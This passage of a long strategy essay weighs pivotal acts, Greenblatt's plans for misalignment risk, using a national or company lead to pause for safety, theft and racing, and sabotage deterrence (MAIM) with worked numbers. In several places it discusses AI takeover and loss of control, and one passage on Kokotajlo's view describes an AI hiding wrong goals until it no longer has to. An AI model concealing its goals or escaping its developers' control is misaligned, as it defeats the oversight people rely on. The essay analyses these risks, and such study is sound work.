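Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, was more concerned about time. He expected that once somebody knew how to build AGI, an AI would destroy the world within a few years unless someone prevented it. Careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, and every extra committee or approval would slow them further. Bensinger distinguished between a project being unlikely to cause a disaster itself and reducing the overall chance of one. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from the tests, but the lack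 of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a project delayed until it no longer matters does no harm itself, but it doesn't stop other projects from causing a disaster.

This is a strong objection to a process that begins only when AGI arrives. If negotiating and enforcing an agreement takes three years, a window of three months to two years is too short. But a process can begin earlier, and safeguards that are already in place might work even in a fast takeoff. Critch's proposal depends most on early warning, because outsiders are supposed to act after seeing impressive but less dangerous systems. If capabilities grow smoothly, such systems will exist, but in a fast takeoff they may appear only shortly before the dangerous ones.

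Bensinger doubts that progress will be so smooth. He sees AGI as an invention that either works or doesn't, rather than a slight improvement on earlier technology. Another participant thought that people's intuitions about continuity were behind much of the disagreement, and gave planned pivotal acts a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger thought that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2 to 5 percent chance that it will be a pivotal process.

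### An AI that can do the job and be trusted with it

Even if all four premises are true, the leader may not be able to carry out a pivotal act. The leader would need an AI that can do something its developers can't. Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. If a weak system were enough, people could probably do the job today. An AI that can defeat the leader's rivals could also defeat the leader, so the developers can't rely on its weakness to keep them safe. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design keeps it stable.

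The developers also can't practice disarming the world's AI projects, because people would notice the attempts. With a harmless task, they might let an AI try a million times and correct its mistakes. Here, the AI has to behave well in a situation very different from its training, and a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to correct it. Christiano replies that developers could train AI on many smaller tasks and then combine the skills, and that they can learn a lot from experiments before the decisive attempt.

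The sensible choice is therefore the least dangerous task that would still be enough. Ngo suggested having the AI speed up alignment research, which aims to get AI to do what its developers intend. Yudkowsky thought this was among the more dangerous options, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would much prefer a system that only proves theorems, but he doesn't know of any theorem whose proof would save the world. Christiano is more hopeful about Ngo's idea because he expects AI to become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and thinks people can check its proposals much more easily than they could invent them.

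How trustworthy the AI must be depends on what would happen without the attempt. An attempt with a 20 percent chance of ending well that otherwise kills everyone would quadruple humanity's chance of survival if that chance were otherwise 5 percent, but cut it by two-thirds if it were otherwise 60 percent. Yudkowsky is so pessimistic about the alternatives that he would accept an AI with a somewhat less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Christiano thinks ordinary efforts to change policy are unlikely to succeed by historical standards, but still have a much better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity overall.

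Wei Dai thinks that MIRI's plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden problem. A cautious team would never switch the AI on, which would make the project pointless, and switching it on anyway would be reckless. Byrnes replies that a large international project would have much the same problems, and that somebody else would build the AI first if the project waited for the whole world to agree. A government might have more authority than a small team, at least among its own citizens, but Barnett and Scher warn that a US national project would also risk misalignment and war.

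The leader also needs time to make its AI trustworthy. If the leader is 12 months ahead and the intervention takes three, it has nine months for safety work. Yudkowsky thinks a textbook from 100 years in the future, full of simple methods that work, would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without that textbook, he doesn't think people are on course to solve the problem in time. So on his account, a pivotal act is necessary, but probably nobody will be able to carry one out safely.

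## When is it worth building a lead and spending it on safety?

A leader that can't safely disarm its rivals might still get far enough ahead to slow down and make its own AI safer before they catch up. This can work only if the lead is long enough, the leader is willing to give up part of it, and the rivals neither steal the leader's work nor attack.

### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

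He thought developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff, or move much of their computing power to alignment research, to make AI safe. He expected the United States to race ahead without stopping if its lead was only two months, but with a lead of about two years, it could use some of that time for safety.

Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty was unrealistic. He expected each government to be tempted to cheat, because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign would also realize that it might never catch up if it fell a few months behind. He proposed offering China a deal later, once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

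The United States hasn't built a two-year lead, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it and its allies could get 12 to 24 months ahead by closing loopholes in chip export controls and stopping Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. (Anthropic competes with those labs, so it would also gain commercially.)

### Greenblatt's ladder of plans

How much safety work is possible depends on who is willing to make time for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranged the possibilities by the political will they require:

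| Plan | Who makes room for safety | Time or resources | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Hurried safety work, then a possibly makeshift handoff to AI |
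| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power | Getting some safety research out of AI and preparing for a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Mostly attempts to increase political will |

A handoff means letting AI systems manage the research that produces their successors, including the safety research. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. These are personal judgments, but they show how much he thinks time and political will reduce the risk. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

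The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes what a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months might do under Plan C. By default, the company keeps improving its AI until it is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The company then pauses and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy and better at safety work before handing over control.

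A company gets more from each month of pausing if it pauses later, because more capable AI can do more safety research. But if the company waits too long, its staff may no longer be able to control the AI or understand its work. The company also can't use its whole lead for the pause, because the AI systems will need time to build their own successors carefully. If it is nine months ahead and reserves two months for that work, it can pause for seven.

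According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows this plan. Plan D is for companies whose leaders won't pause at all. *Ten people on the inside*, a post that Greenblatt helped to inspire, describes a level of caution that would make the overall risk minimal if every developer adopted it, but suggests that competition will probably prevent this.

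### How *AI 2040* changed the plans

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario called *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, for how to delay superintelligence by ten years. *AI 2040* labels its plans with the same letters as Greenblatt, but its Plans B, C and D put more emphasis on what the United States does about China.

Under Plan D, American companies race to superintelligence as fast as they can. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the world is still mostly on this path. Under Plan C, the government uses up the American lead by regulating AI companies as much as it can without letting China win. Kokotajlo said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that such rules can't slow development by more than a few months.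 Under Plan B, the United States also fights China, possibly by sabotaging its AI projects, to gain more time to spend on safety.

In the group's short scenarios for all three plans, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance with a deal. The group would prefer a verified slowdown (Plan A), and it also considers a complete shutdown (Plan S).

Kokotajlo doubts that a few months are enough to solve alignment. An AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer has to, so developers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some of the training with a different design. Safe systems may also take longer to train. He expects the work to take more than a year and isn't sure that even ten years would be enough. If he is right, Plan C will usually fail for lack of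 time, even if the company does everything it promised.

### A six-month lead in a fast and a slow takeoff

Suppose the leader's AI matches human researchers six months before its rival's does, and both projects would then need the same amount of time to reach superintelligence.

If takeoff lasts three months, the leader could finish in month three. The rival would start in month six and finish in month nine. The leader could therefore pause for almost six months, taking nearly nine months over its takeoff instead of three, and still finish first.

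If takeoff lasts three years, the leader could finish in month 36 and the rival in month 42. The same pause would lengthen the leader's takeoff by only about a sixth.

Whether the pause makes a difference depends on how long the safety work takes. If it takes eight months, a six-month lead is essential in the fast takeoff but unnecessary in the slow one. If it takes two years, the lead doesn't matter in either case, because the fast takeoff is too short even with the pause and the slow one is long enough without it. Spending a lead turns failure into success only when

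takeoff time < time needed for safety < takeoff time + lead

For a six-month lead, this means safety work that takes three to nine months in the fast takeoff, or 36 to 42 months in the slow one. Greenblatt's own forecast lies between these cases. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and to beat all humans at their jobs probably within a year of that. If takeoff lasts a year, a six-month lead would give developers up to 18 months instead of 12.

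The example favors the leader by counting every month of takeoff as useful time for safety work and keeping none in reserve. It also gives every month equal weight, although AI may do far more research in the last month than in the first.

A six-month lead adds most to the time for safety in the fast takeoff, but that is also when the rival has most reason to fear it. The leader could have superintelligence before the rival's AI matches human researchers, whereas in the slow takeoff the rival is never more than six months behind on a path that takes 36 months.

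### Will the leader stop?

A company that has worked for years to get ahead may not want to slow down. The roadmap forecasts that AI companies will improve their systems too quickly and that chief executives will push hard to stay ahead of competitors. It also discusses a more extreme option than slowing down, called "self immolation", in which the leader stops improving its AI, lets others overtake it, and shares its safety research with them. This might turn out to be the right choice, but the roadmap treats it as very unlikely to happen.

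Companies have made smaller promises of this kind before. OpenAI said it would give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superhuman AI, but it closed the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI never kept the promise.

Even a leader willing to pause for safety may not know how long it can pause. Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that countries can't know what their rivals have developed in secret or stolen. He gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. A leader that thinks it is nine months ahead when it is only three might pause for too long and lose. If it allows for this uncertainty, it may hardly pause at all.

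How the leader got ahead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that when AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Suppose a company makes two years of progress in one year and then pauses for a year. It resumes development on the same date as if it had never hurried, but it has had one year less to work with weaker AI and one year more to work with stronger AI.

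This could be a good exchange for alignment researchers, who can learn more and get more help from stronger systems. It is worse for anyone trying to pass laws or negotiate agreements, because they have less time before the stronger systems arrive. If the rival speeds up in response, the company may not gain a year. A lead gained by slowing a rival down, for example with export controls, doesn't use up the leader's own time for safety.

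### Can the lead survive theft and copying?

Aschenbrenner regarded theft as the main weakness of the American position. He expected that within a few years, American algorithms might be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought that someone could explain the most important ideas in an hour-long call, and that Chinese spies could easily get into American labs. If China stole an AI that could do AI research, and then took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence first.

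A company that plans to pause has to work on security before the pause begins, because security is hard to improve quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale on which only the top level can withstand the most determined operations by well-funded states. In 2025, people generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to bring a company to level four or five. If a rival with enough chips steals the leader's model on the first day of a six-month pause and doesn't pause itself, it could end up six months ahead.

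Yet copying can also reduce what the leader gives up by pausing. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese AI progress depends largely on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. The roadmap covers a case in which American security is bad and most Chinese progress comes from leaked models and algorithms. The leader then loses almost nothing by slowing down early, because its rival soon has nothing new to copy. American companies might do best to go only as fast as China would by default, a policy the roadmap calls "China match".

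This stops working once the rival has an AI that can do research by itself, because the rival then needs nothing new from the leader. A country whose secrets leak therefore has a reason to spend its lead early, before such an AI exists. But a pause is more productive later, when AI can do much of the safety work. As a compromise, the roadmap suggests matching China's pace at first and saving the real pause until AI is capable enough for the handoff.

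### Does racing defeat itself?

A rival can also respond with war, not just theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two beliefs that lead people to favor a race, and argues that they also make racing extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

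If both beliefs are true, a country losing the race has a reason to attack before the leading country finishes. It might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centers, hoping the conflict wouldn't become nuclear. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build very powerful AI, in which the trailing countries regularly started a direct military conflict.

They consider three ways a leader might avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no need to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but rivals could notice the huge amounts of hardware and electricity it would need. Finally, rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but this requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spend on safety. The leader also faces a dilemma over security, because it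 may lose its lead if spies can get in, but keeping them out may lead rivals to attack.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about loss of control. Superintelligence would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene in time. But the faster AI improves, the less time developers have to learn how to control it. An AI that could defeat the armies of great powers would also be a deadly threat to its own country if it escaped control.

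Even an AI that stayed under control could threaten the leading country's political system. A small group that controlled it would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think that winning the race could end democracy, which is what an American lead is usually meant to protect.

These arguments don't all count equally against a leader that plans to pause. The loss-of-control argument applies mostly to leaders that keep racing, since the purpose of a pause is to reduce that danger. The war argument becomes stronger as the lead grows. A two-year lead gives developers more time for safety work, but it also gives rivals less hope of catching up and more time to prepare an attack. A pause might help prevent a coup by giving courts and lawmakers time to act, but only if they know what is happening, and the secrecy that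 protects the lead from spies can also keep lawmakers from finding out.

A supporter of the strategy could give up the belief that superintelligence would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubt that a slight lead would be enough to make it so. If AI progress comes in small steps, an AI at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, but the leader would also have less to fear from coming second and therefore less reason to hurry.

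The choice also depends on what the rival would do if the leader held back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

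Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no country is certain to race, and that racing could provoke an opponent that would otherwise hold back. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. In 2025, they saw little sign that a government-led race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), written with Matthew Rendall, they still find that China doesn't appear set on racing to superintelligence. This makes it more plausible that restraint would work, although a country that isn't racing today could start later.

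### Does a lead help in negotiations?

People who want democracies to hold a lead reply that it would make an agreement easier to reach. Anthropic argues that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. When the two countries are almost level, companies feel pressure to skip safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also proposes extending the American lead, to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations.

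There is some precedent for such a deal. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner used this as his model. Kokotajlo also sees a similarity, because in both cases the leading country restrains itself to get a deal. But he points out that nuclear weapons hardly ever endanger their owner, whereas a country's own AI might turn on it. The leader in AI therefore has more to gain from a deal than the nuclear powers did.

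A lead may make a rival more willing to negotiate without making it trust the leader's promises. Aschenbrenner would offer the deal once it was clear that the United States would win. To accept, China would then have to believe that a country able to destroy its nuclear deterrent would leave it alone. Drexler warns that a country that sees itself losing might take extreme measures, possibly including the use of nuclear weapons. So the leader would probably do better to offer a deal earlier, while its rival can still refuse, and to let the rival verify the leader's compliance. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

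If there is no deal, the leader needs another way to end the race safely. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what good it does to build AGI a year or two before China if China then catches up. Under the roadmap, the leader could give its alignment methods to everyone, but competitors would use them only if they required few extra resources. It could also persuade governments to restrict the other projects, or let its own AI outpace or sabotage them. Outpacing or sabotaging them would again require one actor to overpower the rest, using an AI it had made trustworthy during its lead.

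## What must be true for threats of sabotage to deter a race?

A country that is behind in AI may have more reason to use sabotage than the leader, because it can't expect to win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 to turn this incentive into a system of deterrence. The idea is that no state will bid for dominance if its rivals' threats to disable the attempt are credible.

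### A threat whether the project succeeds or fails

A state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence project. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it might overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents and dictate terms to them. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone, even if the rival's intentions were peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect even the leading state's allies to worry about a loss of control.

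TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies the argument to three countries. If China were about to reach superintelligence first, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. China would have the same reason to threaten the United States, and so would Russia, which has little chance of building it first. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

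A state might escalate its response in steps, from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought states were already approaching such a standoff, because large AI projects were easy to spy on and hard to protect. They also recommended that governments make the standoff more stable, for example by agreeing on inspections, explaining what would provoke them, and building data centers far from cities. Their prediction could be right even if their recommendation is bad, since states might sabotage each other's projects whether or not anybody thinks they should.

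Barnett and Scher cite Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's as precedents for this kind of sabotage, but they point out that states have mostly carried out such attacks in wartime. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asked why states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls.

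For threats of sabotage to deter a race, four things have to be true:

- Rivals notice a dangerous project while they can still stop it.
- They are able to disable it.
- They can do so without provoking unacceptable retaliation, which may depend on whether the victim can tell who attacked.
- Both sides have a similar idea of what would trigger an attack.

### Is there enough time to respond?

A rival has to notice the project, decide what to do and carry out an attack before the leader's advantage becomes irreversible. Barnett and Scher consider this a key challenge for any standoff of this kind. As an inequality, the condition is

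time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the first visible sign to an irreversible advantage

Suppose a government needs 60 days to confirm what it is seeing, 30 days to decide and 15 days to act, for a total of 105 days. If the leader's advantage becomes irreversible 12 months after the first visible sign, the government has about 260 days to spare. If it becomes irreversible after three months, the attack comes about two weeks too late.

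The first visible sign of a takeoff may appear well after it begins. If a project stays hidden for the first nine months of a 12-month takeoff, its rivals have only three months to respond, the same as if they had noticed a three-month takeoff on its first day.

Abecassis warns that once AI does all the research, it might improve too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from fully automated AI R&D to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. But in the example above, three months is too short and 12 months is enough, so "months to years" includes both cases where MAIM fails and cases where it works.

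A government could save time by deciding in advance how it will respond. If this cut the decision from 30 days to ten, the total would fall to 85 days, just short enough for the three-month takeoff. However, the government would also have less time to discover that it had made a mistake. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats a warning from an earlier RAND commentary that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". (How deterrence can turn into a rush to strike first is a separate question.)

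MAIM can also fail if takeoff is too slow. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would necessarily let one country dominate the world. If AI improves steadily and China stays a few months behind, or steals the best American models, it may never face a large gap. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that states have less reason to attack while they are confident the gap will stay small. But if AI R&D speeds up, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability.

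MAIM therefore suits takeoffs that are fast enough to make a lead dangerous but slow enough for rivals to respond before the lead becomes irreversible. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice.

### What can rivals see?

A government can know that a rival's AI project exists without knowing how advanced it is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which had cost much less than American companies' models. Spies also have to watch many labs at once, some with several sites, and governments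 may spread false information to make their projects look less advanced than they are.

A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China is racing to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new model design and let China win the race. Waiting for more evidence makes a false alarm less likely, but it also delays detection, which is most dangerous in a fast takeoff.

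False alarms may be common even if foreign analysts are good. Suppose a country has 20 large computing projects, and one of them is a bid for dominance. If analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognizing the dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of misjudging each harmless one, they will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two out of three alarms will be false.

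Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states might attack on bad information even if nobody had proposed a deterrence system, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to talk and inspect each other's projects. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work, because a state can't credibly threaten to stop a project it can't find.

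Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is circular if the state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something easier to find, such as facilities unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail than to self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with what their spies can already see and add inspections later. In 2025, they thought most AI labs had such lax security that a well-resourced country could easily get their information.

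Barnett and Scher note that MAIM needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, but not secure enough to keep out rival governments. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should avoid aiming for the highest of five security levels, so that rivals can see what projects are doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But a country that wants to protect a lead and use it for safety work needs to keep rival governments out, because they could use the same access to steal its models.

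### What would trigger an attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate for a red line is fully automated AI R&D. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because a country that has crossed it might be very close to superintelligence, leaving its rivals little room for error.

It is also hard to tell when a country has crossed the line. AI can do a slightly larger share of the research every month, so a country can approach full automation without taking a step big enough to justify an attack. It may not even be trying to automate AI research, since an AI that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers can improve a model considerably after its initial training, so a test during training may not reveal what the finished system can do.

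Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons if a cyberattack on critical infrastructure were destructive enough. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and they want governments to keep discussing which specific developments would worry them.

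But their example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might risk nuclear retaliation. The uncertainty that discourages China from attacking the power grid could also discourage it from attacking a data center. American leaders might then dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, even if China meant it.

A state could show that it was serious by starting with a small attack, but this would work as a warning only if the victim knew who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney worry that AI could make attribution harder by imitating another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage disrupts a project whoever is responsible, and the risk of sabotage discourages people from starting one. That may be true of an attack that disables the project, but it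 is less true of a warning, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

Abecassis prefers an earlier red line, based on chip production or on how much computing power a country gathers in its data centers. Rivals can see factories and large data centers more easily than they can judge an algorithm, and they would have more time to respond. But everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

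### Stopping a project or only delaying it

A country that finds a dangerous project in time still has to disable it. Abecassis expects most sabotage to cause delays. Developers who notice a sabotaged training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI companies use different kinds of hardware in different places, and they could switch some of it off before an attack spread. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept going more slowly.

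How much a delay helps depends on how often a rival can repeat the attack. Suppose the first attack comes on day 105 of the 12-month example, when the project has 260 days of work left. Each attack stops work for 60 days, and the rival can attack every 90 days. The project then gets only 30 days of work done in every 90, so the remaining work takes about 800 days. If the developers learn to recover in 20 days, it takes about 340 days.

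An extra year or more could be very valuable if governments used it to negotiate. But Barnett and Scher warn that repeated sabotage may become less effective as both sides strengthen their defenses and use up the available methods of attack. They would then have to find new methods or threaten something worse.

The prospect of losing a project may also be too weak a deterrent. According to the RAND commentary, a country is about as badly off if it gives up a superintelligence project as if a rival destroys it. It loses the project either way, so the threat gives it little reason not to try.

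Suppose winning is worth 100 times what a country's project costs, and a rival's sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. The country still has a 20 percent chance of winning, so on average it gets back 20 times what it spends. Sabotage alone would make the race unprofitable only if it worked more than 99 percent of the time. Otherwise, the rival would also have to threaten a punishment. In this example, if the country were punished every time sabotage succeeded, its loss from each punishment would have to be about 24 times the project's cost.

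Specialists in deterrence distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. Abecassis notes that they often consider denial more stable. MAIM starts as denial, but if sabotage only causes delays, states may have to threaten punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Cautious leaders might be deterred even when the odds favor racing, because they may not want to risk an enormous investment. Leaders who believe that losing the race means losing their country might accept much worse odds.

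Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country. Rivals can threaten to sabotage only projects that use the most dangerous methods, especially fully automated AI R&D. This makes the threat easier to obey, because the country doesn't have to give up AI, only whatever it would gain from the more dangerous method. If it ignores the warnings, it has to spend money protecting its project instead of improving its AI, and its rivals learn more about its intentions.

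### How does this differ from nuclear deterrence?

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison is misleading. The main differences they see are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | An enemy launches missiles | A rival's AI project seems too dangerous |
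| How clear the warning is | A launch is easy to see | Spies have to judge research that may be secret |
| What the response does | Almost certainly causes devastation | May fail, or only delay the project |
| Risk of losing control | The weapons can't launch themselves | AI might escape its developers' control |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to explain why nuclear deterrence works. A country considering a first strike has a probability π of destroying its enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. If it fails, it suffers damage D. Launching the strike costs I in any case. The strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

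(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose a country loses 1 by striking and another 100 if the strike fails and the other side retaliates. If the strike had a 90 percent chance of success, the country would attack when victory was worth more than about 12. With a 10 percent chance, victory would have to be worth more than 910. An arsenal that can survive a first strike therefore makes waiting safe for both sides.

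In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting isn't safe because the winner dominates every field so completely that the loser can't retaliate, and the loser also suffers if the winner's AI escapes control. The assumption that the loser can't retaliate is a strong one. If its nuclear weapons still worked, it could retaliate and would have less reason to join the race.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which held because neither side could get away with a first strike. Under MAIM, both sides must be able to carry out a successful first strike against the other's AI projects, and to keep threatening one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, so critics shouldn't judge it as a form of retaliation. They add that it needs to last only some years, until states can replace it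 with something they can verify.

The comparison with Iran explains how MAIM is supposed to work, but it understates the problem of retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China do and would still have them after an attack on their data centers. MAIM requires each country to accept a serious attack on its territory without responding in a way that leads to nuclear war.

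### Could AI make nuclear deterrence obsolete?

A country's willingness to attack depends partly on whether it expects its nuclear weapons to protect it from a rival's superintelligence. AI might weaken that protection by helping the rival find the country's missile submarines, disable the communications used to command its nuclear weapons, or build better missile defenses.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Luisa Rodriguez that they think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 2026). But they also think AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous without ending deterrence, by encouraging arms races and riskier policies and by giving leaders less time to respond.

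Delaney gives some reasons why deterrence is hard to overcome. A country can disconnect the computers that control its weapons from outside networks, which protects them from many cyberattacks. The attacker also has to destroy almost the entire arsenal at once. If it destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads, the remaining 30 could still kill millions of people.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. Military planners have long considered attacks that would cripple an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them, and such a war might start and end within hours. The near-certainty of retaliation has discouraged these attacks, but Pimpale thinks a large enough lead in AI could make retaliation less certain.

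A trailing country has less need to attack the leader's AI projects if nuclear deterrence will survive superintelligence. If deterrence won't survive, the country has a strong reason to attack, but it must do so while the leader can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage is most credible when the trailing country fears superintelligence more than immediate retaliation.

Whether threats of sabotage deter a race depends as much on what governments believe about AI as on what AI can do. Mazarr finds that Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual competition in which using it widely matters as much as having the best models. A government that holds this view won't risk a war over a data center, even if it ought to be more worried. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to become as alert to the stakes as American ones, and they think opinions could change quickly,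 since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### When projects are underground or scattered

Protecting an AI project from attack doesn't necessarily protect the country, because a rival may turn to more destructive attacks. If a data center is open to cyberattacks, a rival may be able to disable it without killing anyone. If the developers disconnect it from outside networks and put it underground, the rival may need powerful bombs. If they spread the work across many sites, the rival has to attack all of them. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

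Delaney notes that the United States might be unable to tell that a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional warhead, so even a conventional attack could look like a nuclear one. China could instead detonate a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to damage electronics across the United States, but this would also knock out much of the power grid. A country with only these options might decide not to attack, and would then have lost its ability to deter the project. If it did attack, the result could be a nuclear war.

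Hendrycks and Khoja thought in 2025 that advanced AI projects were still too big and gave off too much heat to hide underground easily. Protecting them would take so much time and money that a country might fall behind in the race. This may change as AI becomes cheaper to train. One of Delaney's readers assumed that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost about $4 million after five years, and a government could hide it much more easily.

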